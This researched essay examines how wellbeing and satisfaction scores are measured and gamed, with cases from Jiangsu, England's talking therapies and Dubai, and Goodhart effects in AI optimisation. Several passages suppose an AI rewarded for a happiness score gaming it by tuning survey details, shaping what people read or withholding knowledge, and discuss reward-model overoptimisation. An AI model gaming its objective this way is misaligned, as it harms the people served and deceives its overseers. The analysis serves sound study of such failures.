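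In a companion study with Jiannan Zhou, the four economists tried such questions on more than 3,000 people online. They found large differences in how people used the scales, and these were related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for the differences changed the results of some standard analyses but had little effect on others.

The correction assumes that people rate circles and lives in a similar way, but someone who is modest about their own life has no reason to be modest about a circle. Other calibration questions are closer to the subject because they describe a fictional person and ask how satisfied that person is. But people fill in the missing details differently, perhaps from their own circumstances, so they may not all be rating the same life.

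### Rescaling and adaptation

A person's reporting function can also change over the years, which researchers call rescaling. Suppose a woman answers 6 on the ladder in 2010. By 2020 she has better health and a safer job, but she has also seen more of what a good life can include, and her idea of a 10 has moved up. She answers 6 again. If an interviewer then asks her to rate her 2010 life by her current standards, she gives it a 4. By those standards her life has improved by two steps, but her 2010 and 2020 answers show no change.

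The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik looked for rescaling in old American surveys in which people rated both their present and their past lives. Their paper, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, compares how people remembered an earlier period with how people had rated it at the time, and uses the difference to correct the happiness series. In the uncorrected series, American happiness has hardly risen since the 1950s, despite enormous economic growth. In the corrected series, it rose substantially until the early 2000s, roughly in line with income, health and education. Prati and Senik think rescaling could also explain why Ukrainians have reported about as much life satisfaction during the war as before it.

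The correction depends on people's memories, which Prati and Senik themselves found to be biased. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), they compared people's memories of their past satisfaction with what the same people had reported years earlier. Happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had worsened. If Americans were mostly happy and remembered the past as worse than it was, the method would find progress even if there was none. The corrected series shows that flat averages are compatible with large improvements, but it is weaker evidence that the improvements took place.

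Rescaling is easy to confuse with hedonic adaptation, in which the inner state itself returns towards its old level. Suppose a family moves from a damp flat to a dry one, and the mother's answer rises from 6 to 7, then falls back to 6 within two years. She may have adapted, so that the new flat no longer gives her any pleasure and the benefit of the move has largely gone. Or she may have rescaled, so that she is as pleased with the flat as ever but now requires more for a 7. Her answers are the same in both cases, so an AI that ranked policies by their long-run effect on the score would drop the housing programme even if the benefit had lasted. It would also have a reason to keep people from finding out how much better their lives could be, because that knowledge could lower their scores.

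Replication Index describes a third possibility, rising aspirations. The mother might start comparing her flat with nicer ones and become less satisfied with it. Her inner judgement would then have changed along with her standards, so this is not just a change in how she uses numbers. It is harder to say whether it would count as corruption if somebody else had changed her standards on purpose.

An older theory, the "hedonic treadmill", held that people return to their usual level of happiness after almost anything. Studies that follow the same people for years have found that adaptation is often only partial. Long-term unemployed people remain less satisfied until they find work. People who become disabled often have a lasting drop in wellbeing. People born with a disability tend to report higher wellbeing than those who acquire one later, perhaps because they formed their goals with the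 disability in mind. A stable partner seems to bring most people a lasting gain, although the boost from a wedding may be temporary. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that winners of large prizes in Sweden remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

### Can anyone compare average happiness?

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, averages would depend on an assumption about the distances between answers. Survey answers are ordinal, so they show that a 7 is higher than a 6 but not by how much. Suppose that everyone in one village says they are "pretty happy", while in another 40% say "not too happy" and 60% say "very happy". If an analyst codes the three answers as 1, 2 and 3, the first village averages 2.0 and the second 2.2. But if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice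 as large as the next one, the codes should be 0, 2 and 3. The second village then averages 1.8, below the first village's unchanged 2.0.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang took this argument further in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Each answer covers a range of inner states, and nobody can see where in that range a person is. Benjamin and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, a researcher can therefore be sure one group is happier on average only if its lowest answer is higher than the other group's highest, which almost never happens.

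Researchers usually get around the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang showed that this secures the ranking only if the two curves are equally wide. Suppose group A has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Group A looks happier. But suppose each further point on the scale stands for twice as much happiness as the one before, so that a score of x is worth 2 to the power x. For a bell curve, the averages are then:

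- Group A: 2^(7 + 0.35 × 1²) ≈ 163
- Group B: 2^(6 + 0.35 × 2²) ≈ 167

Group B now comes out ahead because more of its members are near the top, where each point now counts for much more. The survey answers don't rule out this way of counting. The same problem arises when a government compares one country before and after a policy that changes how spread out people's answers are.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik reply that reversals like this usually require extreme assumptions. In *How threatening are transformations of reported happiness to subjective wellbeing research?*, they use a Dutch survey in which the same people rated their happiness from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100. If people who answered 7 in one group had been much happier than people who answered 7 in another, their answers on the 100-point scale should have differed too, but Benjamin and colleagues report that the differences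 were small for many kinds of groups. From 4 upwards, the steps on the 10-point scale also corresponded to roughly equal steps on the 100-point scale, whereas in the example above each step was twice the size of the last.

Kaiser and Vendrik's evidence makes Bond and Lang's reversals look unlikely in practice, but it does not refute their logic. The 100-point scale has a reporting function of its own, and people could be stretching both scales in the same way. It is also weak evidence about questions with only three or four answers, like the one in the village example. And Kaiser and Vendrik agree that ratios between effects are fragile, even where the direction of each effect is secure. Economists use such ratios to work out, for example, how much money would make up for losing a job. An AI dividing a budget among programmes would also need them to know how many times more good one programme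 does than another.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing medians, which do not depend on the size of the steps, although medians are harder to use in cost-benefit analysis. Liu and Netzer propose using the time people take to answer. People tend to decide quickly when a choice is easy, so someone who says "happy" at once is probably well inside that category, while someone who hesitates is probably near its edge.

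Kaiser and Andrew Oswald addressed the dispute by testing whether people's ratings of their feelings predict what they do. For *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), they used about 700,000 observations of people in Germany, Britain and Australia. The less satisfied people said they were with their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave later. People who reported low satisfaction with their health were more likely to visit a hospital later. The relationships were nearly linear, and a single rating predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

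That result would be hard to explain if people picked their numbers arbitrarily. National differences also cannot consist only of cultural habits in answering surveys, because, according to Replication Index, immigrants' wellbeing tends to end up closer to the average in their new country than to the average in the one they left. This doesn't prove that the steps on the scale are equal, because people could leave their jobs in a regular pattern even if the steps were uneven. But the answers are informative enough for most practical purposes, as long as nobody is trying to change them without changing people's lives.

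### How errors become levers

Errors in wellbeing surveys usually do less damage than their size suggests. Random errors largely cancel out. If each person's answer is off by about 2 points in a random direction, the average of 1,000 answers will typically be off by only about 0.06 (2 divided by the square root of 1,000). A constant bias does not average out, but it disappears from comparisons. If having an interviewer present adds 0.3 to the average every year, the year-to-year change is still correct. Partly for these reasons, research on what makes people satisfied with their lives appears to be more reliable than the international rankings.

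Neither protection works once somebody chooses the errors for their effect on the score. Suppose a survey involves twenty minor decisions, such as whether to use the phone or the web, what to ask first and how often to call people back, and each moves the average up or down by 0.05 points. If the people making these decisions ignore the effect on the score, the errors mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.2 points. If they pick the higher-scoring option every time, the average rises by one point without improving anyone's life. That is half the increase the government in the opening case asked for.

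An independent statistics office could keep the AI from making those twenty decisions, but it could not control what people read in the week before the interview or what they have come to think a score of 10 requires. An official with a target to meet might find one or two of these ways to raise the score and be too embarrassed to use them. An AI rewarded for the score could test thousands of small changes and keep whichever ones raised the average, including some that no survey researcher has studied.

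## What happened when governments and services were judged by wellbeing scores?

People whose jobs or budgets depend on a satisfaction score have sometimes raised it without making anyone more satisfied. The known cases are few, and some rest on second-hand accounts, but they suggest which methods people try when they need a higher score. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013), the economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus argue that whole countries should expect the same. They claim that nobody can trust a national happiness index once raising it has become the government's main goal, even if the index was accurate before, because the goal gives both citizens and politicians a reason to distort it.

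### Why a happiness target invites distortion

Citizens could use the survey to reward or punish the government. Frey and Gallus give the example of a left-wing woman living under a right-wing government, who might report less happiness than she feels to show disapproval. A right-wing man might report more than he feels. Neither risks anything, because nobody can check how happy they are, and Frey and Gallus doubt that many people would feel guilty about misreporting.

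The average could move either way. If 30% of people oppose the government and lower their answers by 2 points, while 20% support it and raise theirs by 1 point, the average falls by 0.4 points even though nobody's life has changed.

A purely calculating citizen would have almost nothing to gain by lying in a wellbeing survey, because in a survey of 1,000 people, answering 0 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.007 points. Frey and Gallus offer no data on strategic answers, and Burger and colleagues know of no evidence for them. The closest evidence comes from Deaton and Stone, who found that political questions made discontented people rate their own lives lower, but those people were probably not trying to influence anything.

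The argument about politicians is stronger. Voters normally judge a government on many things, including health, schools, transport and foreign policy. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, point out that if voters come to rely on one index instead, the government's chances of re-election depend on that index. A government that fears losing can respond honestly, for example by reducing unemployment or inflation. But policies like these may take years to affect people's happiness, and the election may be sooner. Frey and Gallus describe quicker methods, which follow the stages of a survey:

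1. Before the survey, the government can try to improve the public mood through the media, especially if it controls them.
2. It can design the questionnaire to produce high answers, for instance by asking about politics after happiness instead of before. It can also hold the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day.
3. It can decide who belongs to the population, leaving out prisoners, immigrants or the mentally ill and including visitors.
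4. It can send reminders to people who have not replied and are probably content, but not to people in social housing or areas of high unemployment.
5. It can discard very low answers as "outliers", on the grounds that the people who gave them cannot have been serious.
6. If the index is still too low, it can switch to another measure that gives a better result, such as the Day Reconstruction Method, brain scans or blood pressure.

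Some of these methods work even if every answer is honest. Suppose a statistics office contacts 500 people in a prosperous district, who would answer 8 on average, and 500 in a poor one, who would answer 6. Half of each group replies, and the average is 7. The office then sends reminders only to the prosperous district, and 200 more people reply, which raises the average to about 7.3. The office can also raise the average by discarding the lowest answers as outliers. If 3% of people answer 0 and the average is 6, leaving them out raises it to about 6.2.

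Frey and Gallus call such methods dubious but note that governments use them widely and that people tolerate them to some extent. They reserve the word "illegitimate" for plain fraud, such as deleting unhappy people's answers and inventing happy ones. They also mention an extreme option, giving people a pill to make them feel happier. Unlike the other methods, this would change people's feelings as well as their answers.

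Their evidence that governments would do these things comes from economic statistics. They cite a report in The Economist that inflation in Argentina was close to 24% when the official figure was 9.7%, and a European Commission report that found "deliberate misreporting of figures" on Greek government debt. They acknowledge that little research exists on how often governments manipulate data, and neither of their papers gives an example of a government altering a national happiness index.

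They expect happiness figures to be even easier to falsify. Economists can check an inflation rate by collecting prices from shops, but they cannot check whether a person who answered 8 should have answered 6. This is a little too pessimistic, because an outside organisation such as Gallup can ask the same question and compare the averages. But the comparison would catch only large frauds. A government accused of adding half a point could cite the much larger unexplained gap between Gallup's poll and the World Values Survey in Africa.

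### Model answers in Jiangsu

Local officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu went further than anything on the list. In 2008 and 2009, the province conducted telephone surveys to find out whether each area had become a "well-off society". Li Yuanchao had launched them as a major initiative while he was the province's Communist Party secretary, before moving to a national post.

The newspaper Nanjing Morning News investigated how officials in Shiqiao, a town in the city of Nanjing, had prepared for one of these surveys. The blogger Guo Yukuan retold the story in a post that the website China Digital Times published in translation. According to Guo, residents received a booklet called "Sample answers for the prosperity survey", with sixteen questions and the correct answer to each. The correct answer to a question about the family's income in 2008 was "More than 8,000 yuan", and the correct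 answer to the last question, which asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 100, was "Between 90 and 100".

Village officials promised 2,000 yuan to anyone who was chosen for an interview and gave the correct answers. That was a quarter of the yearly family income the booklet told people to claim.

On the day of the survey, many residents' home telephones did not ring. Some went to complain to the telephone authorities and met more than 100 people there with the same problem. According to the article, most of those affected "were either poor, or had previously argued with the cadres" (local officials). Service returned in the afternoon, just after the survey ended.

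Officials in Gaochun, a county about two hours' drive from central Nanjing, gave residents a similar answer sheet. China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate “Well-off Society” Survey Results* reproduces a photograph of the sheet and translates it. Residents were to say they were satisfied or "pretty satisfied" with their housing, the roads, the air, the water and the safety of the neighbourhood, and that their living standards had improved since 2007. Some questions had two acceptable answers, which would have made the results look less uniform. According to a note at the end, residents were to answer other questions, such as their age or address, truthfully.

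The same page includes a post by the blogger Cainiao about a place identified only as "HM". Cainiao wrote that the schools closed on the day of the survey and that the pupils' homework was to stay home by the telephone, pick it up before their parents could, and give the prepared answers. This part of the story is hearsay, since Cainiao learned about it on a visit to the countryside and names no witness.

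The evidence for the rest is better but uneven. The Gaochun sheet is the best supported because it was photographed. The accounts of the Shiqiao booklet, the reward and the dead telephones come from a blogger's summary of a newspaper investigation. The summary doesn't prove that officials had the telephones cut off, but the timing and which households were affected make an ordinary fault hard to believe.

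Frey and Gallus treat dishonest citizens and dishonest governments as separate problems, but in Jiangsu they occurred together. Local officials got citizens to give false answers in order to deceive the provincial government above them. The province's survey design was reasonable. Interviewers from a provincial polling centre called randomly chosen telephone numbers, and local officials could not change the questions or the results. But they could influence the people who answered, and possibly which phones rang.

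Coaching can also spread between villages. Suppose the residents of one village would honestly average 60 out of 100, and officials persuade half of them to answer 95. The village's score rises to 77.5. A neighbouring village where people honestly average 75 now ranks below it, so its officials have a reason to print a booklet too. If every village does so, the province learns almost nothing from the survey, not even which villages need help.

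### Later happiness targets in China

Jiangyin, another city in Jiangsu, made happiness an official aim and won a national award for innovation in local government. NPR's *Chinese Experiment Seeks Secrets To Happiness* describes the "Happy Jiangyin" project in 2010, four years after it began. The city had set targets for healthcare, employment and charity, and each person was supposed to donate at least $7.35 a year. By official figures, urban salaries had grown by 48% in four years and rural unemployment had fallen to 2.9%.

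Robb Willer, a Berkeley sociologist who visited the city, saw new civic centres and centres for older people, and considered such changes "unambiguously positive". But he also wondered how hard it was to become a member of the community, and whether barriers to membership kept the reported numbers high. Choosing who belongs to the population is the third method on Frey and Gallus's list. Willer only asked whether this was happening, and Jiangyin's urban residents had about four times the national average income, so a high score would not have been surprising anyway.

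In *Analysis of Gross National Happiness to Be Included in Government Performance Evaluation*, Xing and Wang (2011) drew on Jiangyin's experience to argue that China should make happiness a legal part of its government evaluations. They also wanted more than one kind of evaluator, which would make it harder for officials to judge their own performance.

Chinese governments now commission opinion polls on a large scale. ChinaFile's *Elections?* is based on about 1,400 notices from government offices seeking contractors, many for polls about satisfaction or people's sense of security. One notice contained the questionnaire for a 2018 survey in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing. Most questions offered two positive answers, such as "Good" and "Relatively good", but only one negative answer, "Not good". If people with no opinion had picked an answer to one of these questions at random, about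 two thirds of them would have counted as positive.

The notices do not show whether the district wrote the questions this way on purpose. But a researcher at the Tianjin Academy of Social Sciences, who reviewed 99 local government polls from 2011 to 2014, wrote that some local governments run their own polls "for political gain" and use them to deceive their superiors.

The same notices contain evidence of honest effort. In 2019 the police and the Communist Party's law committee in Guangdong hired two contractors to measure people's sense of security. One was to interview people by telephone and the other in person, and they were to swap methods after six months. An office that only wanted a flattering number would have had little reason to pay for this cross-check.

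China's national rules also suggest that the leadership knows about the problem. In 2019 the leadership told those who assess officials not to rely only on growth figures or opinion polls. China's National Bureau of Statistics' *公众生态环境满意度调查制度* (2025), the rules for a survey of public satisfaction with the environment, quotes a law that forbids officials from telling people to give false data or even hinting that they should. The booklet in Shiqiao would have broken that rule. The law cannot prevent every such attempt, but it gives residents grounds for a complaint.

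An outsider often cannot tell an honest high score from a false one. In 2021 the office that assesses local officials in Wujin, a district in Jiangsu, commissioned a satisfaction survey. The Wujin District Statistics Bureau visited randomly chosen homes, handed out 2,000 questionnaires and got 1,996 valid ones back. When asked about the local economy, 85.4% of people were "very satisfied", 13.3% were fairly satisfied, 1.3% were neutral and none were dissatisfied.

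The bureau sensibly had people fill in the form themselves and return it sealed. Wujin's economy may also have been doing well. But 1,996 people rarely agree so completely, and even if nobody coached them, some may have worried that an official would read their answers. Whatever the cause, a score so close to the maximum is of little use for comparing towns or finding out what to improve.

### Recovery rates in England's talking therapies

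England's National Health Service (NHS) provides therapy for depression and anxiety to more than a million people a year through NHS Talking Therapies, which was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) until 2023. Patients rate themselves on questionnaires, often at the end of a session, and the service uses the answers to decide whether they have recovered. The government wants at least 50% of eligible patients to recover. The questionnaires cover symptoms, not life satisfaction, but they have the same weakness as life satisfaction surveys because the only evidence is what the patient reports.

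Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, surveyed 650 IAPT workers in 2019, and 41% said someone had asked them to manipulate data. She presented the results at a British Sociological Association conference (2021). According to the association's press release, managers encouraged therapists to coach patients to give positive answers and to repeat questionnaires until the result was good. Managers also encouraged them to fill in the forms for patients who had dropped out without notice, and to record a positive outcome.

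One therapist described instructions not to upload extra questionnaires that showed a specific anxiety disorder, so that the service could discharge the patient and count a recovery. The therapist added that people "often come back within weeks of discharge".

Repeating a questionnaire can raise the recorded recovery rate even if patients answer sincerely and get no better. Suppose a patient has good and bad days, and on any given day has a 30% chance of scoring well enough to count as recovered. If the therapist asks on up to three days and stops at the first good score, the chance of recording a recovery rises from 30% to about 66% (1 − 0.7³), assuming the days are independent.

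Cotton's 41% is not a reliable estimate for the whole workforce. The press release omits how she recruited the 650 workers and how many others declined, and therapists with a grievance had more reason to respond. The figure also counts requests, so it does not measure how many therapists complied or how much the national recovery rate changed as a result. But 41% of 650 is about 270 people, too many to easily blame on one or two bad managers.

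The NHS disputed the criticism. Its mental health director, Claire Murdoch, said that the NHS collects patients' views on the service outside treatment sessions, "when the therapist is not present", and that therapists with concerns about the data should report them to their professional body (Dalton, 2021, *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims*, the Independent). Her reply is relevant to the claim that therapists coached patients on what to say about the service. It does not address the claims about filling in forms for absent patients or leaving questionnaires out of the record, since a therapist can do both without the patient in the room.

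A service can also reach a recovery target through the way it defines recovery, without anyone falsifying a form. PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* gives these figures for the year 2021/22:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Doctors or patients made a referral | 1.81 million |
| Entered treatment | 1.24 million |
| Finished a course (two or more sessions) | 688,000 |

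The official recovery rate was 50.2% of the people who finished treatment, just above the target. If that rate applied to all 688,000 who finished, about 345,000 people recovered, or 28% of those who entered treatment. The service would have missed its target if about 1,400 fewer patients had counted as recovered.

The true rate among everyone who entered treatment was probably higher than 28%, because some people who left early had presumably got better. The NHS says most people who do not complete a course have more serious problems than the programme is designed to treat. That may be a good reason to send them elsewhere, but it also means the official rate leaves out many of the patients least likely to recover. The rate may also miss relapses, because several NHS trusts do not follow up patients after treatment and so have no record of whether a recovery lasted.

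The waiting times show a similar pattern. The target was for 75% of patients who finished a course to start treatment within six weeks, and 91.1% did. The average wait was 21 days for the first session and another 50 days for the second, but the target covered only the first wait. A patient with both of these waits would have a second session after about ten weeks and still count as meeting the target. These averages do not prove that managers deliberately shifted the delay to after the first session, since a service short of therapists might offer quick first appointments for good medical reasons.

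Cotton's surveys also suggest harm to therapists, which patient recovery rates don't measure. Among those working in IAPT, 68% said they had experienced depression or anxiety as a result of the way the service managed their performance.

### Dubai's live happiness ratings

Dubai's Happiness Meter is closer to the constant feedback an AI system would use. It asks customers to choose a happy, neutral or unhappy face after they use a service on a website, in an app or at a counter. Geray (2019), in *Smart Dubai Happiness Meter in Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, reports that people cast more than 22.5 million votes between the launch in 2015 and the end of 2018. The city's overall score reached 90% in 2018.

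City leaders can watch the results change in real time, down to a single counter in an office. Organisations can see how they rank against others, which Geray describes as an incentive to improve. According to Geray, several organisations raised their scores by acting on complaints, and customers left more than 650,000 comments explaining what they liked or disliked. A satisfaction score should work this way, so that when an office simplifies a confusing form that made people unhappy, both the service and the score improve.

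Geray documents no gaming of the Meter. He works for Smart Dubai, the office that designed and runs it, so his case study is not an independent test, but that doesn't show that gaming occurred. The easiest way for staff to game the Meter would probably be to influence who votes. Suppose 70 of a counter's 100 customers are happy. If everybody votes, the counter scores 70%. If the clerk points out the screen mainly to people who are smiling, perhaps 56 of the happy customers vote and only 14 of the others, and the counter scores 80%. Collecting millions of votes would not correct this, because unhappy customers would still be less likely to vote.

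The Meter also measures only satisfaction with services, which is much narrower than its name suggests. Someone can be happy with how quickly a clerk renewed their licence but unhappy with most of their life. Smart Dubai's stated aim is to make Dubai the happiest city on earth, and it uses surveys and social media as well as the Meter. If officials treated the Meter's 90% as progress towards that aim, they would be using satisfaction with services as a stand-in for satisfaction with life, and the number could rise for years without residents' lives improving much.

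### What was cheap to change, and who noticed

In Jiangsu and England, people are said to have changed whichever part of the process they could. Officials in Shiqiao, who had no control over the questionnaire, knew the residents. Therapists handled the forms, although they could not set the threshold for recovery. Influencing the scores this way cost much less than improving the conditions behind them. Suppose 1,000 families in a town each earn 1,000 yuan less than the income in the booklet, and interviewers will call 50 of them. Paying those 50 families 2,000 yuan each to give the desired answers would cost 100,000 yuan. Making up the missing income for all 1,000 would cost 1 million yuan, and the town would have to pay it again the next year.

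Frey and Gallus present no evidence of a comparable scandal over a happiness average at a national statistics office. Yet they describe these offices as "far from independent" and often under heavy pressure from governments, and note that in some countries the body that constructs the index is attached to the prime minister's office. Professional standards may have held up anyway, or there may have been few scandals because life satisfaction averages have seldom decided who keeps a job or wins an election, which gives few people much reason to tamper with them. The record so far is not enough to separate these two explanations, and it is weak evidence about what would happen in the opening case, where the AI's whole purpose is to raise the average.

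The allegations of gaming became public because residents talked to a newspaper, someone photographed an answer sheet, and therapists answered a researcher's survey. The scores alone did not reveal it, since a happiness rating of 95 or a recovery rate of 50.2% could be genuine. Each scheme needed the cooperation of many people, and some of them objected. Because the allegations depended on people speaking out, it is impossible to estimate how common gaming is. A scheme in which everyone kept quiet would look like a success, and honest surveys rarely make the news.

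An AI that controlled the messages people read, or the order in which a service contacted them, might be able to raise wellbeing scores without asking anyone to lie. There would then be no booklet to photograph or manager's instruction to report, and residents might not know that the AI had influenced their answers.

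## Why does maximizing an imperfect measure break its link with wellbeing?

The schemes in Jiangsu and England depended on people willing to mislead. But a score can diverge from wellbeing even if everyone is honest, because choosing whatever scores highest changes what a high score means. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this happens into four Goodhart effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

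### The four Goodhart effects

The regressional effect occurs because every score contains some error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a large error in its favour. Suppose a health ministry tries a different programme in each of fifty towns and adopts the one from the town where life satisfaction rose most. The programme is probably good, but the survey in that town probably also happened to reach unusually contented people.

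The extremal effect appears when optimization pushes people into conditions that researchers never observed when they tested the measure. Researchers might find that, among people who spend up to three hours a day with friends, each hour is associated with 0.3 points more life satisfaction. An AI that extrapolated this trend to twelve hours would predict a gain of 3.6 points, even though that schedule would leave hardly any time for work or solitude.

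The causal Goodhart effect arises when someone changes something that accompanies wellbeing but doesn't cause it. People who report high wellbeing smile more in company, but an AI that paid people to smile would leave the rest of their lives unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, a system may learn to earn reward by writing longer answers that are no better.

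In the adversarial effect, an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure, as village officials in Jiangsu exploited the province's. Manheim and Garrabrant also retell a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the reward the British authorities paid for dead ones. The AI in the opening case is in a similar position to the breeders, because the government wants wellbeing but rewards the score.

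The four effects often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant think the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the measure, which is why they are especially concerned about AI.

### Why the best score is partly luck

The regressional effect is the simplest of the four, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. A basic model of it is:

M = W + E

M is a policy's score, W is its true effect on wellbeing and E is the error. Assume that W and E are independent and that each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. All three are measured in standard deviations of W across the available policies rather than points on a survey scale, so a score can be higher than 10.

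Suppose the AI chooses a policy because it scores 3. W and E vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the score, and the policy's expected W is only 1.5. More generally:

expected W = M × variance of W ÷ (variance of W + variance of E)

If the error had a variance of 4, the expected W would be 0.6.

The policy that scores 3 is still a good choice, with only about a 2% chance of making people worse off. Searching more policies also helps: the best of 1,000 would score about 4.6, with an expected W of 2.3, and the best of a million about 6.9, with an expected W of 3.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. Among the top policies, the score gradually stops distinguishing better from worse, but wellbeing keeps rising.

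*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI, suggests that the regressional effect is the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". In the example, that means halving each score before acting on it. This leaves the ranking unchanged if every policy has the same amount of error, but the correction can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. A policy that scores 3 in a small trial, with an error variance of 1, has an expected W of 1.5. One that scores 2 in a larger trial, with an error variance of 0.25, has an expected W of 1.6 and is the better choice.

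*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their ranking, so an imperfect measure does not have to lead to harm. The danger depends on how the error relates to what optimization favours.

### Heavy-tailed error

The result changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The table keeps W as before and compares two error distributions with the same mean and variance. The heavy-tailed one is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

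| Score (M) | Expected W, bell-curve error | Expected W, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

The two columns agree at a score of 3 but are far apart at 10. Under a bell curve, a score of 10 most likely comes from a W of about 5 and an E of about 5, because two values of 5 are more probable than a single value of 10. With heavy-tailed error, a score of 10 more likely comes from one very large error, so it carries almost no information about W. About one policy in 4,500 would score above 10 with heavy-tailed error, compared with about one in a trillion under the bell curve. An official who compared twenty policies would probably never see such a score, but an AI that compared tens of thousands would find several and choose the highest.

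Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of value and has sufficiently heavier tails, then as the required score rises, the expected value of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options, which is the same as choosing at random.

Kwa and colleagues also showed that a common precaution can fail. Developers who train a language model on people's ratings usually penalize it for straying far from its original behavior. With heavy-tailed error, a system can still earn an enormous average reward while hardly straying. If one kind of action earned a million points, taking it once in every 10,000 actions would raise the average by 100 points.

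Even a high correlation between a measure and the goal offers little protection when the measure's error is heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective a chooser can be before further selection becomes counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49% of options. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These are rough figures for particular distributions, and a chooser can be much more selective when the error follows a bell curve. But Killingsworth found a correlation of only 0.61 between mood and life satisfaction, and nobody can calculate how closely either correlates with wellbeing itself.

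Expected wellbeing can also fall below the average if the policies with the largest errors are harmful. If one policy in 1,000 intimidated people into giving high answers, it might have a W of −2 and an E of 8, for a score of 6. About ten of 10,000 policies would be of this kind, and the other 9,990, with bell-curve errors, would probably all score lower. The top ten would then all make people worse off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that in the worst case there is no limit to the harm, even if the error averages zero at every level of the true goal. In another case where the error and the goal are linked, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that optimization drives the goal to its minimum.

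El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer whatever it shows them. They generated 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how easily users' tastes would shift. The measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The best version for users had a true satisfaction score of 56,539, while the version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction score of 986. This toy model is relevant to wellbeing surveys because an AI that runs public services would also change the people whose answers it is trying to raise.

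Whether real errors have heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models (systems trained to predict people's ratings), one small and one medium-sized, and found that the rewards looked mostly thin-tailed. This is reassuring, although they think the errors in such models are probably not independent of value. It is also only indirect evidence about wellbeing surveys, whose errors come from other sources, such as question order and how people use the scale.

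### Giving things the wrong weight

The errors discussed so far have been random, but a measure can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term misweighting for a measure that covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong.

Happiness questions may do this with money. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people in the United States: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national sample and Cornell students. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. The researchers asked people which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life.

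Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as friends, free time or a shorter commute, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Among the Denver patients who answered both questions, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose more money, and only 1% showed the reverse pattern. Among the students, the figures were 23% and 1%. As a check, the researchers also offered students an apple or an orange, where only enjoyment should matter, and only 5% gave conflicting answers.

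Happiness questions also underweighted things other than money. Among the students, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status helped explain choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted happiness. An AI that maximized answers to a single happiness question would therefore give people less of some things than they would choose for themselves. Life satisfaction matched people's choices somewhat better than happiness did. In Denver, it conflicted with them 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of two happiness questions.

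The mismatch between the students' choices and their predicted happiness is modest. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised that to only 41%. The choices were also hypothetical, and predictions of happiness can be wrong. It is also unclear whether the choices are the better guide to wellbeing. Some psychologists think people give too little weight to their feelings when they choose, in which case the students who chose the better-paid job were making a mistake. On a hedonist theory of wellbeing, it could then be correct for a happiness question to give money less weight, but on a desire theory this undercounts part of wellbeing.

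### Goods that the score leaves out

The damage can be greater when a measure gives no weight to something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose objective covers only some of the things a person values. Its example is a website with four goals, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The website's algorithm is scored on only two of them. As the algorithm optimizes those two, the total value across all four goals rises at first and then falls, whichever two are chosen.

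In a two-good version of the same model, people value comfort and control over their own lives equally, but the AI's score counts only comfort. Resources are limited, so comfort² + control² cannot exceed 100. People start with little comfort and a lot of control.

| Comfort (the score) | Control (left out) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
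| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

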